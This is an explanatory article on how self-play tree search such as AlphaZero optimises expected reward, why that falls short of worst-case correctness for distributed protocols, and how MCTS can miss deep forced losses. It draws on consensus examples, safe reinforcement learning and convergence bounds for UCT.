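# Expected Reward and Worst-Case Guarantees in Self-Play Search

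## Games, policies, tree search and correctness properties

In self-play search, a program learns to play a game well by playing against copies of itself, looking ahead through a tree of possible moves, and learning from the results. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, used it to build AlphaGo Zero, which won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, a program that had itself beaten top professionals 60–0. A Go program can lose some games and still be superb. Researchers have since applied the same kind of search to the design of protocols, the rules that several machines follow when they exchange messages, and a protocol has to work in every case. Hui, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Provably Correct Distributed Protocols Without Human Knowledge*, call a protocol that works 99.9% of the time "useless", because one failing case,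 such as a failure pattern that leaves a database inconsistent, is enough to rule it out.

### Games, policies and adversaries

In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one side gains the other side loses. Go and chess are zero-sum because a win counts +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser, and a draw in chess counts 0 for both. The state is everything about the current situation that affects what can happen next, such as the position of the pieces and whose turn it is. A policy is a rule that gives the move to make in each state, or the probability of making each move.

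The adversary makes all the choices that the policy does not control. In chess, the adversary is the opponent. In a network of machines, it is whatever determines which messages are lost, and it need not be malicious. A scenario is one complete set of adversary choices. For protocols, Hui and colleagues define a scenario as the starting value of every machine plus a list of lost messages, with the sender, receiver and round for each.

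Reward is the number a policy receives at each step, and the return is the total over a whole run. Board games usually give no reward until the end, so the return is simply the result. The expected return is the average return when the other side's choices follow a given probability distribution. Tamassia and Böhmer (2025), in *Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes*, write it in the standard form:

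V(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here s is the starting state, r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and E is the average over everything random. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less; with γ = 1 the formula is a plain sum. The worst-case value is the smallest V(s) that any adversary can force on the policy, so defining it requires no probabilities for the adversary.

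A small consensus problem illustrates both expected reward and the worst case. Three machines each start with a 0 or a 1, and those that survive must agree on one value. Every machine sends its value to the other two, then decides on the smallest value it has seen. At most one machine may crash while sending, losing one or both of its messages. There are 8 combinations of starting values and 10 patterns of loss (one with no loss and three for each machine that might crash), which makes 80 scenarios. The survivors agree in 74 of them. In the other six, the crashing machine held the only 0 and its message reached just one of the others, so one survivor decides 0 and the other decides 1.

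Agreement scores +1 and disagreement scores −1. If all 80 scenarios are equally likely, the expected return is (74 − 6)/80 = 0.85. If messages go missing in only one run in a thousand, and everything else is equally likely, the expected return rises to about 0.9998. The worst-case value is −1 in both cases.

### Safety and liveness

A safety property requires that something bad never happens, for example that no two machines ever decide differently. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. In *A Lattice-Theoretic Characterization of Safety and Liveness*, Manolios and Trefler credit the distinction to the computer scientist Leslie Lamport. Surfing Complexity's *A liveness example in TLA+* (2024) illustrates both properties with traffic lights. The north–south and east–west lights must never be green at the same time (safety), and a red light must eventually turn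 green (liveness).

A finite run can refute a safety property but not a liveness property. If two traffic lights must never both be green, a single moment with both green violates that safety property, whatever happens afterwards. If a red light must eventually turn green, a driver who has waited ten minutes cannot tell whether the light is broken or slow. *Safety and Liveness* (Tripakis, 2019) formally defines a liveness property as one for which every finite run has some infinite continuation that satisfies it.

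A deadline removes the difficulty. For example, "the light turns green within two minutes" is a safety property, because two minutes of red refute it. The protocols that Hui and colleagues study run for a fixed number of rounds and must decide in the last one, so we can tell from a finished run whether every surviving machine decided.

### Model checking and counterexamples

Model checking is exhaustive automatic checking that no run of a formal model violates a stated property. The user supplies both the model and the property in a precise notation. Hui and colleagues, for instance, write agreement as the requirement that no pair of machines exists in which one has decided 0 and the other 1. If the checker finds no violation, the property holds for that model. Otherwise, it returns a counterexample, a concrete scenario that anyone can replay to see the candidate fail. For the three-machine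 rule above, a counterexample might be that machine 1 starts with 0, machines 2 and 3 start with 1, and the message from machine 1 to machine 3 is lost.

With a fixed number of machines, the crudest method is to list every combination of starting values and failure patterns and run the protocol on each. If any of the six messages in a round may be lost, three machines with starting values of 0 or 1 have 8 × 64 = 512 possible scenarios over one round and 32,768 over two. A protocol that handled 99.9% of the two-round scenarios would still fail in about 33. More efficient checkers use symmetry to skip cases that differ only in the machines' names, or they use an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical constraints has a solution. Hui and colleagues point out that this type of check covers only the number of machines in the model. A guarantee for any number of machines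 requires an inductive proof.

### Monte Carlo tree search

Tree search finds good moves, whereas model checking evaluates a finished candidate. Until 2006 most game programs used minimax search, which tries every move and every reply to some depth and gives each position the value of the best move for the side whose turn it is. According to Plaat's *Learning to Play* (2020), a player has around 35 available moves in the middle of a chess game and around 200 in Go. The larger number made a full search of this sort infeasible for Go. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which Rémi Coulom introduced in 2006, samples lines of play instead.

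MCTS grows a tree in which each node is a position and the root is the present one. Every node stores how many simulations have passed through it and how many of those ended in a win. One simulation has four steps:

1. Selection. Start at the root and follow the tree downwards, choosing the highest-scoring branch at each node, until a node has a child not yet in the tree.
2. Expansion. Add one such child.
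3. Simulation. Play the game out from the new node, in the original method with random moves, and note the result. Later programs evaluate the new node with a neural network instead.
4. Backup. Update the counts of the new node and every node above it with that result.

The score used in selection has to balance two aims: to follow moves that have done well, and to try moves about which little is known. Kocsis and Szepesvári, in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*, treated each node as a row of slot machines with unknown payouts, a well-studied problem in statistics, and took over a known rule for choosing which machine to play next. Their rule is UCT, short for upper confidence bounds applied to trees. In its common form, the score of child j is:

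UCT(j) = wⱼ/nⱼ + C · √(ln n / nⱼ)

The first term is the child's win rate, with wⱼ wins in nⱼ visits. The second term is a bonus for rarely visited children, and n in this term is the number of visits to the parent. The bonus shrinks each time the search visits the child and grows slowly when the search visits its siblings instead. The constant C sets the weight of the bonus relative to the win rate.

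Plaat works through a tiny tree with C = 1. The root has two moves, a and b, and positions c and d lie below a. The search tries each move at the root once before using the formula.

| Simulation | UCT score of a | UCT score of b | Node added | Result | Record of a | Record of b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | – | a | win | 1 of 1 | – |
| 2 | – | – | b | loss | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| 3 | 1.83 | 0.83 | c | win | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 |
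| 4 | 1.74 | 1.05 | d | win | 3 of 3 | 0 of 1 |

Plaat prints 1.63 and 1.04 in the last row, an arithmetic slip that does not change the choice. Before the third simulation, a scores 1/1 + √(ln 2 / 1) = 1.83. By the fourth, the bonus for a has fallen and the bonus for b has grown. If every later simulation through a also wins, the search returns to b at the eleventh simulation, when b scores 1.52 and a scores 1.51.

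Backup keeps a running average of each move's results. Murphy (2025) writes the update in *Reinforcement Learning* as Q ← Q + (u − Q)/N, where Q is the stored value of a move, u is the new result and N is the number of visits, including the new one. If the fifth simulation went through a, for its fourth visit, and lost, the value of a would drop from 1 to 1 + (0 − 1)/4 = 0.75.

In a two-player game, moves alternate down the tree, and a good result for one side is bad for the other. Kocsis and Szepesvári therefore reverse the sign of the values at the opponent's nodes, so that selection there favours moves that are good for the opponent. When time runs out, the program usually plays the root move with the most visits rather than the one with the highest win rate. Plaat explains that a high win rate may rest on a handful of simulations, while a high visit count means the move kept scoring well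 as more simulations were run.

### The AlphaZero training loop

Random playouts are a crude way to judge a position. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero replaces them with a neural network. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) extends the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) under the name AlphaZero. The open-source chess program Leela Chess Zero follows the same design, according to the project's *Alphazero Primer*.

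The network takes a position and produces two outputs. One is a probability for each move, p, which acts as a first guess at what to play. The other is a single number, v, which estimates how the game will end. In the tree search, v takes the place of the playout result, and p enters the selection score. The resulting rule is PUCT:

PUCT(s, a) = Q(s, a) + C · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Q(s, a) is the average value of the simulations that chose move a in state s. P(s, a) is the network's probability for that move, called the prior. N(s) is the number of visits to s, and N(s, a) is the number of times the search chose a there. As in UCT, the second term favours moves with few visits, but here it also scales with the prior.

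Suppose the network assigns priors of 0.2 to move a and 0.8 to move b in the tree above. Just before the fourth simulation, with C = 1, a scores 1.12 and b scores 0.69, so the search selects a. With C = 2, the scores are 1.23 and 1.39, so the search selects b despite its one loss. Some programs increase C slowly with the number of visits. *Monte-Carlo Graph Search for AlphaZero* (2020) describes a version in which C starts at 2.5 and rises by less than 0.1 over the first 1,600 visits.

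Training begins with random network parameters and repeats a cycle. The program plays games against itself, and in every position it runs a search, which for AlphaGo Zero meant 1,600 simulations in about 0.4 seconds. The visit counts at the root give a new set of move probabilities, π, and the program draws its move from them. At the end of the game it records the result z, which in AlphaZero is +1, 0 or −1. It then adjusts the network to reduce this quantity, summed over many stored positions:

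loss = (z − v)² − Σ πₐ log pₐ + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises a wrong forecast of the result. The second, a sum over all moves a, is smallest when the network's probabilities p match the search probabilities π. The third keeps the network's parameters θ small, which helps prevent overfitting. The updated network then guides the next round of searches.

The cycle works because search usually finds better moves than the network proposes alone. When Silver and colleagues tested AlphaGo Zero, the network had an Elo rating of 3,055 when it played its most probable move without search, and 5,185 with search. A gap of only 200 points means that the stronger side wins about 75% of the time.

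In self-play, as Murphy describes it, the program models its opponent using its own policy with the roles reversed, so it can treat the opponent as part of the environment. The result z therefore comes from a game against a copy of the same program. AlphaGo Zero used such games to estimate the probability of winning. AlphaZero has to account for draws, so it estimates and optimises the expected outcome.

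## When maximising expected reward gives a guarantee and when it does not

AlphaZero's training raises an average score, whereas a correctness property has to hold in every scenario. The two aims can still coincide. Suppose that a policy earns 1 for a correct run and 0 for an incorrect one, with no discounting, and that there are finitely many scenarios. Scenario i has probability pᵢ, and cᵢ is 1 if the policy is correct in that scenario and 0 if it fails. Then:

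expected return = Σ pᵢcᵢ = 1 − (total probability of the scenarios in which the policy fails)

worst-case value = the smallest cᵢ

The expected return equals 1 if and only if the policy is correct in every scenario of positive probability. So if a correct policy exists and every scenario has positive probability, any policy that exactly maximises the expected return is correct in every scenario. If no correct policy exists, exact maximisation still produces a policy that minimises the probability of failure, but its expected return is below 1.

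### One fault in 10,000 scenarios

Suppose there are 10,000 equally likely scenarios and a policy fails in one of them. Its expected return is 0.9999 and its worst-case value is 0. A policy that fails in 9,999 of the scenarios also has a worst-case value of 0. One reason to train on expected return is that it rises each time training fixes a failure, while the worst-case value stays at 0 until none remain.

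The guarantee does not cover policies that are only close to optimal. If the least likely scenario has probability p_min, the expected return must exceed 1 − p_min to rule out every fault. That threshold is 0.9999 here, and about 0.99997 for the 32,768 two-round scenarios above if they are equally likely.

Scenarios are rarely equally likely. If the faulty one has a probability of one in a billion, the expected return is 0.999999999, and fixing the fault would barely raise it. If the training distribution gives the scenario no probability at all, the expected return is exactly 1, but the worst-case value is still 0. Self-play can produce such gaps because a line of play that the opposing copy never chooses does not affect the expected return.

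In a large game, a program cannot compute the expected return exactly and has to estimate it from sample runs. The chance that N independent random tests all miss a scenario of probability p is (1 − p)^N. For p = 1/10,000:

| Random tests | Chance that all of them miss the fault |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 37% |
| 30,000 | 5% |
| 46,000 | 1% |

Ten thousand random tests miss the fault so often because they repeat some scenarios and skip others. Exhaustive model checking would be certain to find it, because it tests each of the ten thousand scenarios once. An opponent trained to look for faults may also find it sooner than random tests do. If 30,000 random tests find no failure, we can be 95% confident that the policy fails in fewer than about 1 in 10,000 runs, but not certain that it never fails.

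### Learning from temporal-logic specifications

The example assumed known probabilities, but a learner often has to discover them by trial. Theorists who study what a learner can guarantee in that case usually write the requirement in linear temporal logic (LTL), a notation for properties of runs with operators such as "always" and "eventually". The usual standard of success is PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning. A PAC learner must, with high probability, produce a policy whose value is within a chosen distance ε of the best, and the number of samples it needs must not depend on the unknown probabilities.

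Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, proved that PAC learning is possible for an LTL formula if and only if there is a fixed number of steps after which we can always tell whether a run satisfies it. The obstacle, as in the table, is that a learner can miss a rare transition. In N attempts, it sees a transition of probability p with probability at most 1 − (1 − p)^N, and for any N, a small enough p makes this negligible.

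*A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) proved the impossibility for safety properties with a very small system that can stay in its starting mode or switch permanently to a second one. One mode never fails and the other fails with probability δ at each step, but the learner does not know which is which. If δ is one in a million, a learner that takes 100,000 steps has at least a 90% chance of seeing no failure. Yet a policy that stays forever in the unsafe mode will eventually fail with probability 1.

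A deadline avoids this impossibility, so protocols with a fixed number of rounds are learnable. Even then, PAC learning does not guarantee correctness. In the 10,000-scenario example, excluding a faulty policy would require ε below 0.0001, and the learner would still have a small chance of missing that target.

Discounting can also make a learner prefer a policy that sometimes fails over one that always succeeds. Suppose a policy earns 1 when it reaches a goal, and γ = 0.99. Policy A always reaches the goal but takes 100 steps, so its expected discounted return is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. Policy B reaches the goal in one step 90% of the time and otherwise never, so its expected discounted return is about 0.89. A learner that maximises this return prefers B. Alur and colleagues proved that no choice of discounted rewards prevents this for every set of transition probabilities, even if the rewards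 depend on the whole history. The same holds for safety properties. Board games and fixed-round protocols avoid this problem because they can use γ = 1 and a single reward at the end.

For runs without a deadline, the long-run average reward per step can represent both "always safe" and "eventually reaches the goal", but a tiny error in the estimated probabilities can change the best policy completely. General LTL formulas can be correctly converted to discounted reward if the discount factor is close enough to 1, but how close it must be depends on the unknown probabilities. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, a 2026 thesis, derives better bounds for such parameters and shows how to choose them from the environment's properties.

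Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, give a guarantee in the limit rather than after a fixed number of samples. They study reachability, the requirement that a run eventually enters a target state. PAC learning becomes possible here given the smallest nonzero transition probability, so their algorithm uses a guess for it. In stage k, the algorithm uses 1/2ᵏ as the assumed lower bound on nonzero transition probabilities, as its tolerance ε, and as its permitted chance of error.

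Eventually the guess is low enough, and the tolerance is smaller than the gap in value between optimal policies and the rest. A policy within the tolerance must then be optimal, just as a return above 1 − p_min must belong to a correct policy in the example. The error probabilities allowed at each stage have a finite sum, so with probability 1 the algorithm fails at only finitely many stages. From some stage on, every policy it produces is therefore optimal. But how many stages this takes depends on the unknown probabilities, so a user cannot tell when it is safe to stop.

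### Rewards that trade safety against something else

Designers often reward things besides correctness, such as finishing a protocol in fewer rounds. Suppose a shortcut raises the average reward by d but causes a violation with probability p, and each violation incurs a penalty P. The shortcut changes the expected return by d − pP, so it is worth taking whenever d exceeds pP. With p = 1/10,000 and P = 1,000, pP is 0.1, so a gain of 0.2 is enough to justify the shortcut. A penalty above 2,000 would remove the incentive. If p were one in a million, the penalty would have to exceed 200,000.

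Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, worked out how large the penalty must be in a given environment. In the simplest version of their example, every step costs 1, the goal is two steps away, and an unsafe state that ends the run is one step away. If entering the unsafe state costs only 1, the best policy goes straight there. A penalty above 2 makes the route to the goal better. When the largest reward is at least zero, their general threshold is:

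penalty = (R_max − R_min) · D / C

R_max and R_min are the largest and smallest rewards for a step. D is the longest average time any policy takes to finish from any state. C is roughly the smallest difference between two policies in their chance of finishing safely. The expression has the same form as d/p. Its numerator is the most that a policy could gain by being unsafe, and its denominator is the smallest difference in risk. As C approaches zero, the penalty grows without limit.

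Nangue Tasse and colleagues found that larger penalties for entering lava slowed training in a gridworld where random actions replaced a quarter of the agent's choices. Even a sufficiently large penalty only minimises the chance of an unsafe outcome, which in some environments cannot be reduced to zero.

The difficulty eases when unsafe actions are certain to cause violations. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) covers environments with no randomness, in which any unsafe action leads to a violation within a fixed number of steps. A large enough finite penalty then makes the optimal policy always choose safe actions, because p is 1 and the possible gain is bounded.

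### Constraints, conditional value at risk and robust models

A constraint sets the required level of safety directly. *Position* (2025), which argues for constraints over fixed penalties in deep learning, points out that a penalty coefficient sets only a trade-off, so a poor choice can mean "solving the wrong problem altogether".

In reinforcement learning, the usual constraint limits the expected cost. If each failure costs 1, the faulty policy in the 10,000-scenario example has an expected cost of 0.0001, so it satisfies any budget of 0.0001 or more. A budget of zero would exclude it, but a learner has to estimate the cost from samples, and most samples of 5,000 runs would contain no failure. Nangue Tasse and colleagues set the budget to zero for the two constrained methods they tested, and report that earlier methods still often violated the safety constraints. A constraint can also apply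 to every run. *Expectations or Guarantees?* (Bruyère, Filiot and colleagues, 2014) describes strategies that meet a worst-case threshold and also achieve a good average.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss over only the worst outcomes. At the 1% level, it covers the worst 100 of the 10,000 scenarios. One of these is a failure, so the average loss over them is 1/100 = 0.01. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (Godbout and Durand, 2025) gives an equivalent definition. CVaR at level α is the largest expected loss an adversary can cause if it may multiply the probability of any outcome by up to 1/α, as long as the probabilities still add up to 1. At the 1% level, the adversary can raise the probability of the failure from 0.0001 to 0.01.

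CVaR at the 100% level is the ordinary average, while at the 0.01% level the expected loss in the example is 1, the same as in the worst case. A lower level thus gives a rare fault more weight, but a fault with zero probability still contributes nothing.

CVaR is also harder to optimise than the expected return. A learner can compute an expected return step by step, from the next reward and the value of the next state. Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, explain that the CVaR of the total return depends on entire runs and cannot be computed this way from the original states alone. They add a continuous variable to the state, discretise it, and bound the resulting error. Another common approach adds the current risk level to the state, aiming to train one policy for all levels. Godbout and Durand found a problem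 in which no single policy of this kind is optimal at every starting level.

In an ordinary Markov decision process, the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. A robust one allows for uncertainty about those probabilities. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) describes this as a type of two-player game. One player chooses a policy, and an adversary chooses the transition probabilities from a permitted set. The first player looks for the policy with the highest expected return under the worst permitted probabilities. If the probability of the faulty scenario could be anything up to 0.001, the worst expected loss is 0.001. If the set includes every possible distribution, the adversary can put all the probability on the faulty scenario, and the loss is 1.

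The guarantee covers only the permitted set. In the three-machine problem above, the survivors disagreed in 6 of the 72 scenarios that involved a lost message. Suppose the share of runs with a lost message can be anything up to 1%, and everything else is equally likely. The worst failure rate is then 1% × 6/72, or about 0.08%. Even if every run lost a message, the failure rate would be only 8.3%, because the calculation still averages over the starting values and which messages go missing.

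Efficient algorithms for robust models usually assume "rectangularity", which in its common form lets the adversary choose the probabilities in each state independently. A limit such as "at most one machine may crash" links choices made at different times, so enforcing it requires including the number of crashes so far in the model's state.

### Correct in every run or with probability 1

When runs can go on forever, a requirement may hold with probability 1 and still fail in some possible run. Doyen and Guha (2026), in *Algorithm and Strategy Construction for Sure-Almost-Sure Stochastic Parity Games*, distinguish sure winning, where every possible outcome satisfies the requirement, from almost-sure winning, where the requirement holds with probability 1. Their example is a machine that keeps resending a message until it arrives. If the network loses each copy with probability p, it loses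 the first k copies with probability pᵏ. With p = 0.1, this is one in ten billion after ten copies, and it keeps shrinking towards zero, so the message arrives with probability 1. Delivery is still not sure, because the network could lose every copy.

For safety properties, holding surely and holding almost surely are equivalent if every possible random event has positive probability. A violation shows up within a finite run, and the probability of that run is a product of finitely many positive numbers, so any violation that can happen has positive probability. The distinction matters for liveness properties, such as eventual delivery.

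Almost-sure winning is still a worst-case requirement with respect to the opponent. *Towards Actionable Strategy Certificates in Stochastic Parity Games* (2026) defines a winning strategy as one that satisfies the requirement with at least a given probability whatever the opponent does. The probability comes only from chance events and the players' coin flips, whereas a self-play score also averages over the opponent's choices.

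An almost-sure guarantee can also hold when the estimated probabilities are wrong. Palasamudram and colleagues note that when there is no opponent, the set of states from which a policy can succeed with probability 1 depends only on which transitions are possible. For example, repeatedly resending a message succeeds with probability 1 whether the network loses 10% or 99% of the copies.

### Consensus without time limits

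In some settings, no protocol can satisfy a requirement in every run, but a protocol can satisfy it with probability 1. The best-known example is consensus in an asynchronous network. Every message to a working machine eventually arrives, but it may take arbitrarily long, and the machines have no shared clock. At most one machine may crash, and the others cannot tell whether it has crashed or is slow. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1985) proved in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* that no deterministic protocol can always reach agreement in this setting.

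Their proof treats the order of events as the adversary's choice and constructs a run in which no machine ever decides. A configuration consists of the states of all the machines and the messages still on their way. It is "bivalent" if both 0 and 1 are still possible decisions. The proof has three steps:

1. Some starting configuration is bivalent. Otherwise, the starting values alone would determine the decision. By changing these values one machine at a time, we could find a machine whose value flips the decision. But if that machine crashes before it does anything, the others never learn its value and must decide the same way in both cases.
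2. From any bivalent configuration, the adversary can deliver any given waiting message, perhaps after some other events, and end in another bivalent configuration. If it could not, there would be some other event whose order relative to this delivery settled the decision. If the two events happen at different machines, their order makes no difference. If they happen at the same machine, that machine could fall silent, and the others would have to decide without knowing the order.
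3. The adversary repeats step 2 for each message in turn. Every message arrives and every machine keeps running, but no machine ever decides.

The final run contains no crash, but the machines still cannot wait for everyone because one of them might crash. The protocols that Hui and colleagues study avoid this result because they assume synchronous rounds, in which a message that has not arrived by the end of its round is lost. *Randomized Protocols for Asynchronous Consensus* lists other ways around the result, including randomisation, extra timing assumptions and failure detectors, which provide information about crashes.

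Fischer and colleagues themselves suggested requiring a decision only with probability 1. Ben-Or (1983), in *Another Advantage of Free Choice*, had already found a protocol that achieves this by letting the machines flip coins. (The impossibility result first circulated in 1982.) There are N machines, of which at most t may crash, and t must be less than half of N. Each machine starts with a 0 or a 1 as its current value, and each round works as follows:

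1. Every machine sends its current value to all the machines and waits for N − t values. If more than N/2 of them are the same value v, it proposes v to all the machines. Otherwise, it sends a blank proposal.
2. Every machine waits for N − t proposals. If more than t of them are for v, it decides v. If at least one is for v, it takes v as its current value. If all of them are blank, it flips a coin to choose its current value.

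Two machines cannot propose different values in the same round. Each proposal needs a majority, and any two majorities share at least one machine, which sent the same value to everyone. If a machine decides v, at least t + 1 machines proposed v. Every other machine waits for all but t of the proposals, so it receives at least one proposal for v and takes v as its current value. In the next round, all machines still running decide v. This argument does not depend on the results of the coin flips, so agreement holds in every run.

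Only termination depends on chance. *The correctness proof of Ben-Or's randomized consensus algorithm* (Aguilera and Toueg, 2012) gave the first full proof that the protocol terminates with probability 1. Its adversary sees every message and every past coin flip, and uses them to choose the order of events. The proof groups the rounds into pairs and shows that, whatever the adversary does, some set of coin results within each pair would bring all the machines to the same value. A pair of rounds involves at most 2N coin flips, so the chance of such a result is at least 1/2²ᴺ. With three machines, this bound is 1/64 for each pair. The chance that 300 pairs pass without such a result is below 1%, and it keeps falling with more pairs.

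Ben-Or notes that the protocol's expected number of rounds may grow exponentially with the number of machines, N, although it stays constant if the number of crashes is at most proportional to √N. With random message delays, the machines would probably agree faster if the separate coins were replaced with one shared coin that shows every machine the same result. But Aguilera and Toueg proved that if the number of possible crashes is at least N/3 but less than N/2, the adversary can stop the shared-coin version from ever terminating, with probability at least 1/2. A comparison based on average performance could therefore favour the version that fails against an adversary.

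## Why Monte Carlo tree search can miss forced losses

The gap between the average and the worst case also appears in the search that chooses each move. In minimax search, a single refuting reply determines a position's value. Monte Carlo tree search averages its simulations instead, so a refutation affects the value only in proportion to how often the search visits it.

### One refutation among twenty replies

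Suppose a program scores positions from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win, and must choose between a solid move and a risky one. Every reply to the solid move leads to a value of 0.2. The risky move allows 20 replies, of which 19 lead to 0.6 and one wins immediately for the opponent. The minimax value is 0.2 for the solid move and −1 for the risky one. But if the search has tried each reply once, the average for the risky move is (19 × 0.6 − 1)/20 = 0.52, so it looks like the better choice.

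UCT soon corrects this mistake. At the opponent's nodes it favours moves with good results for the opponent, so most later simulations go to the refutation. If all of them do, the average drops below 0.2 after six more visits and reaches −0.9 after 284. Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2010) explain in *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning* that minimax enters UCT only through this selection step, which takes maxima and minima, while the backup step averages the results.

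A refutation that takes several moves is much harder to find. Suppose every position has 20 legal moves, the opponent has exactly one winning move at each turn, and the program loses whatever it does in between. All other lines still lead to 0.6. While the search samples evenly, the risky move looks like this:

| Moves the opponent needs to win | Share of simulations that find the loss | Average value | Minimax value |
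|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 20 | 0.52 | −1 |
| 2 | 1 in 400 | 0.596 | −1 |
| 3 | 1 in 8,000 | 0.5998 | −1 |

The search does not favor the opponent's first winning move until the simulations below that move start to go badly for the program. It therefore has to find a three-move refutation in reverse order, starting with the last move, in many different positions, then the second, then the first.

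Early results also stay in the average. Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2012), in *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods*, give a formula for the delay. If a position has an average of v after n visits, and every later simulation returns +1, the average reaches a target τ after this many further visits:

n(τ − v)/(1 − τ)

If a position has an average of 0 after 1,000 visits, it takes 2,333 wins in a row to raise the average to 0.7. The average also falls slowly when a position that looked good turns out to be lost.

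They also measured the delay in artificial trees 20 moves deep, with two moves at each position. At the root, the left move won and the right move lost, but the remaining endings were better on average after the losing move. When the first samples favoured the losing move, UCT needed about 148 iterations to recover if the opponent's winning strategy lay near the top of the tree, and about 3,800 if it lay deep. The program's own winning strategy was easy to find in both cases.

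Backing up the best value instead of the average, an obvious remedy, works badly when the values are noisy. If a position has 20 equally good moves and the search tests each with one random playout that is as likely to win as to lose, the best of the 20 results is a win more than 99.999% of the time, even though the true value is 0. Kocsis and Szepesvári tried Monte Carlo planning with minimax backup and found that it chose the wrong move more often than plain averaging, although it would have converged eventually.

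### Convergence in the limit

Kocsis and Szepesvári also stated a convergence theorem for UCT with the exploration bonus multiplied by D, the maximum number of steps in the decision problem. The theorem assumes a fixed number of actions per state and rewards between 0 and 1. As the number of simulations n grows, the average at the root approaches the optimal value, with an error of order log(n)/n. The probability that the search picks a wrong move tends to zero at a polynomial rate.

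Users can't calculate from the theorem how many simulations are enough. Its bound on the probability of a wrong choice after t simulations has the form C · (1/t)^e, where e = (ρ/2)(Δ/36)², Δ is the gap in value between the best and second-best moves, and C and ρ are unspecified constants. If ρ is 1 and the gap is 0.1, e is 1/259,200, so halving the bound takes 2^259,200 times as many simulations.

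This is only an upper bound, and UCT did far better in the paper's experiments, which used random game trees. Each move in these trees has a hidden number, and the sum along the path decides the winner. UCT found the right move after about as many evaluations as alpha-beta, a form of minimax that skips branches which cannot affect the result. These trees suit averaging because a good move raises the total in every line that follows it.

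*Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Shah, Xie and Xu, 2019) showed that the proof of the theorem also had a gap. The slot-machine theory behind UCT's logarithmic bonus assumes that payouts are independent and that their odds never change. Inside a tree, a move's results depend on the search's earlier choices further down, and they drift as those choices improve. One step of the proof assumed an independence that does not hold there. The proof used that step to conclude that averages settle around their means exponentially fast, which is unlikely to be true even for ordinary slot machines.

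Shah and colleagues proved a weaker, polynomial form of this concentration and derived a larger bonus from it. For a move with s visits whose parent has t visits, the bonuses compare as follows, leaving out constants:

| Rule | Bonus | t = 10,000, s = 100 | t = 1,000,000, s = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCT | √(ln t / s) | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Corrected UCT | t^(1/4) / s^(1/2) | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| AlphaGo Zero | t^(1/2) / s | 1.0 | 10 |

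With the corrected bonus, the sampling error at the root shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, but a fixed fraction of the error in the leaf values remains. Shah and colleagues regard AlphaGo Zero's rule as qualitatively similar to theirs, since both return the search to a neglected move much sooner than UCT does.

*Polynomial Regret Concentration of UCB for Non-Deterministic State Transitions* (2025) later extended the concentration result to problems in which actions have random outcomes. In *Agent-UCT*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied a variant of UCT for choosing among AI workflows and verified their argument with the proof checker Lean. On finite trees with fixed rewards, the variant's total loss compared with always choosing the best workflow grows only logarithmically with the number of evaluations. But they add that the constants can grow severely with the depth of the tree.

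### The D-chain

*Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (Coquelin and Munos, 2014; first presented in 2007) uses a small problem to show how bad these constants can be. In the version in *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants* (Orseau and Munos, 2024), a player may continue or stop at each of D steps. Stopping after d continuations gives a reward of 1 − (d + 1)/D, and continuing all the way gives 1. With D = 5, the reward for stopping falls from 0.8 at the first step to 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0, so continuing looks like a mistake until the fifth continuation gives 1.

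Orseau and Munos prove a lower bound on how long AlphaZero's selection rule takes to find the reward of 1. They assume that the learned prior is uniform, so that it gives each of the two moves a probability of 1/2, and they write c for half of the exploration constant. The argument runs as follows:

1. Let m_d be the number of simulations that have passed through the position after d continuations, counted just before the search first reaches the reward of 1. The total number of simulations is then m_0.
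2. Until that moment, the average after d continuations is at most 1 − (d + 1)/D. Stopping one step earlier pays 1 − d/D. The average for stopping is therefore ahead by at least 1/D at every step.
3. The search continues only if the exploration bonus makes up this difference, so c√m_{d−1}/(m_d + 1) must be at least 1/D. Rearranging gives m_{d−1} ≥ (m_d/(cD))².
4. Write x_d for m_d/(cD)². The inequality becomes x_{d−1} ≥ x_d², so this quantity is at least squared with each step back towards the root. If x_d is at least 2, then x_0 is at least 2^(2^d).
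5. To get started, note that continuing has the lower average and the same prior, so it cannot have more visits than stopping. Visits therefore at least double with each step back, which gives m_d ≥ 2^(D−d). This makes x_d at least 2 when d is D − 1 − 2 log₂(cD), rounded down.

The number of simulations T therefore satisfies

T ≥ 2^(2^⌊D − 1 − 2 log₂(cD)⌋)

where the half-brackets mean rounding down. The same steps work for "polynomial UCT", a variant from the original paper whose bonus is the square root of √m_{d−1}/m_d. The inequality is then m_{d−1} ≥ (m_d/D²)², and the exponent D − 1 − 2 log₂(cD) becomes D − 2 − 4 log₂ D. For ordinary UCT the inequality is m_{d−1} ≥ exp(m_d/(2D²)), so each step back adds another exponential instead of a square.

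| Selection rule | D | Least number of simulations |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, c = 2 | 20 | 2^256 |
| AlphaZero, c = 2 | 24 | 2^2048 |
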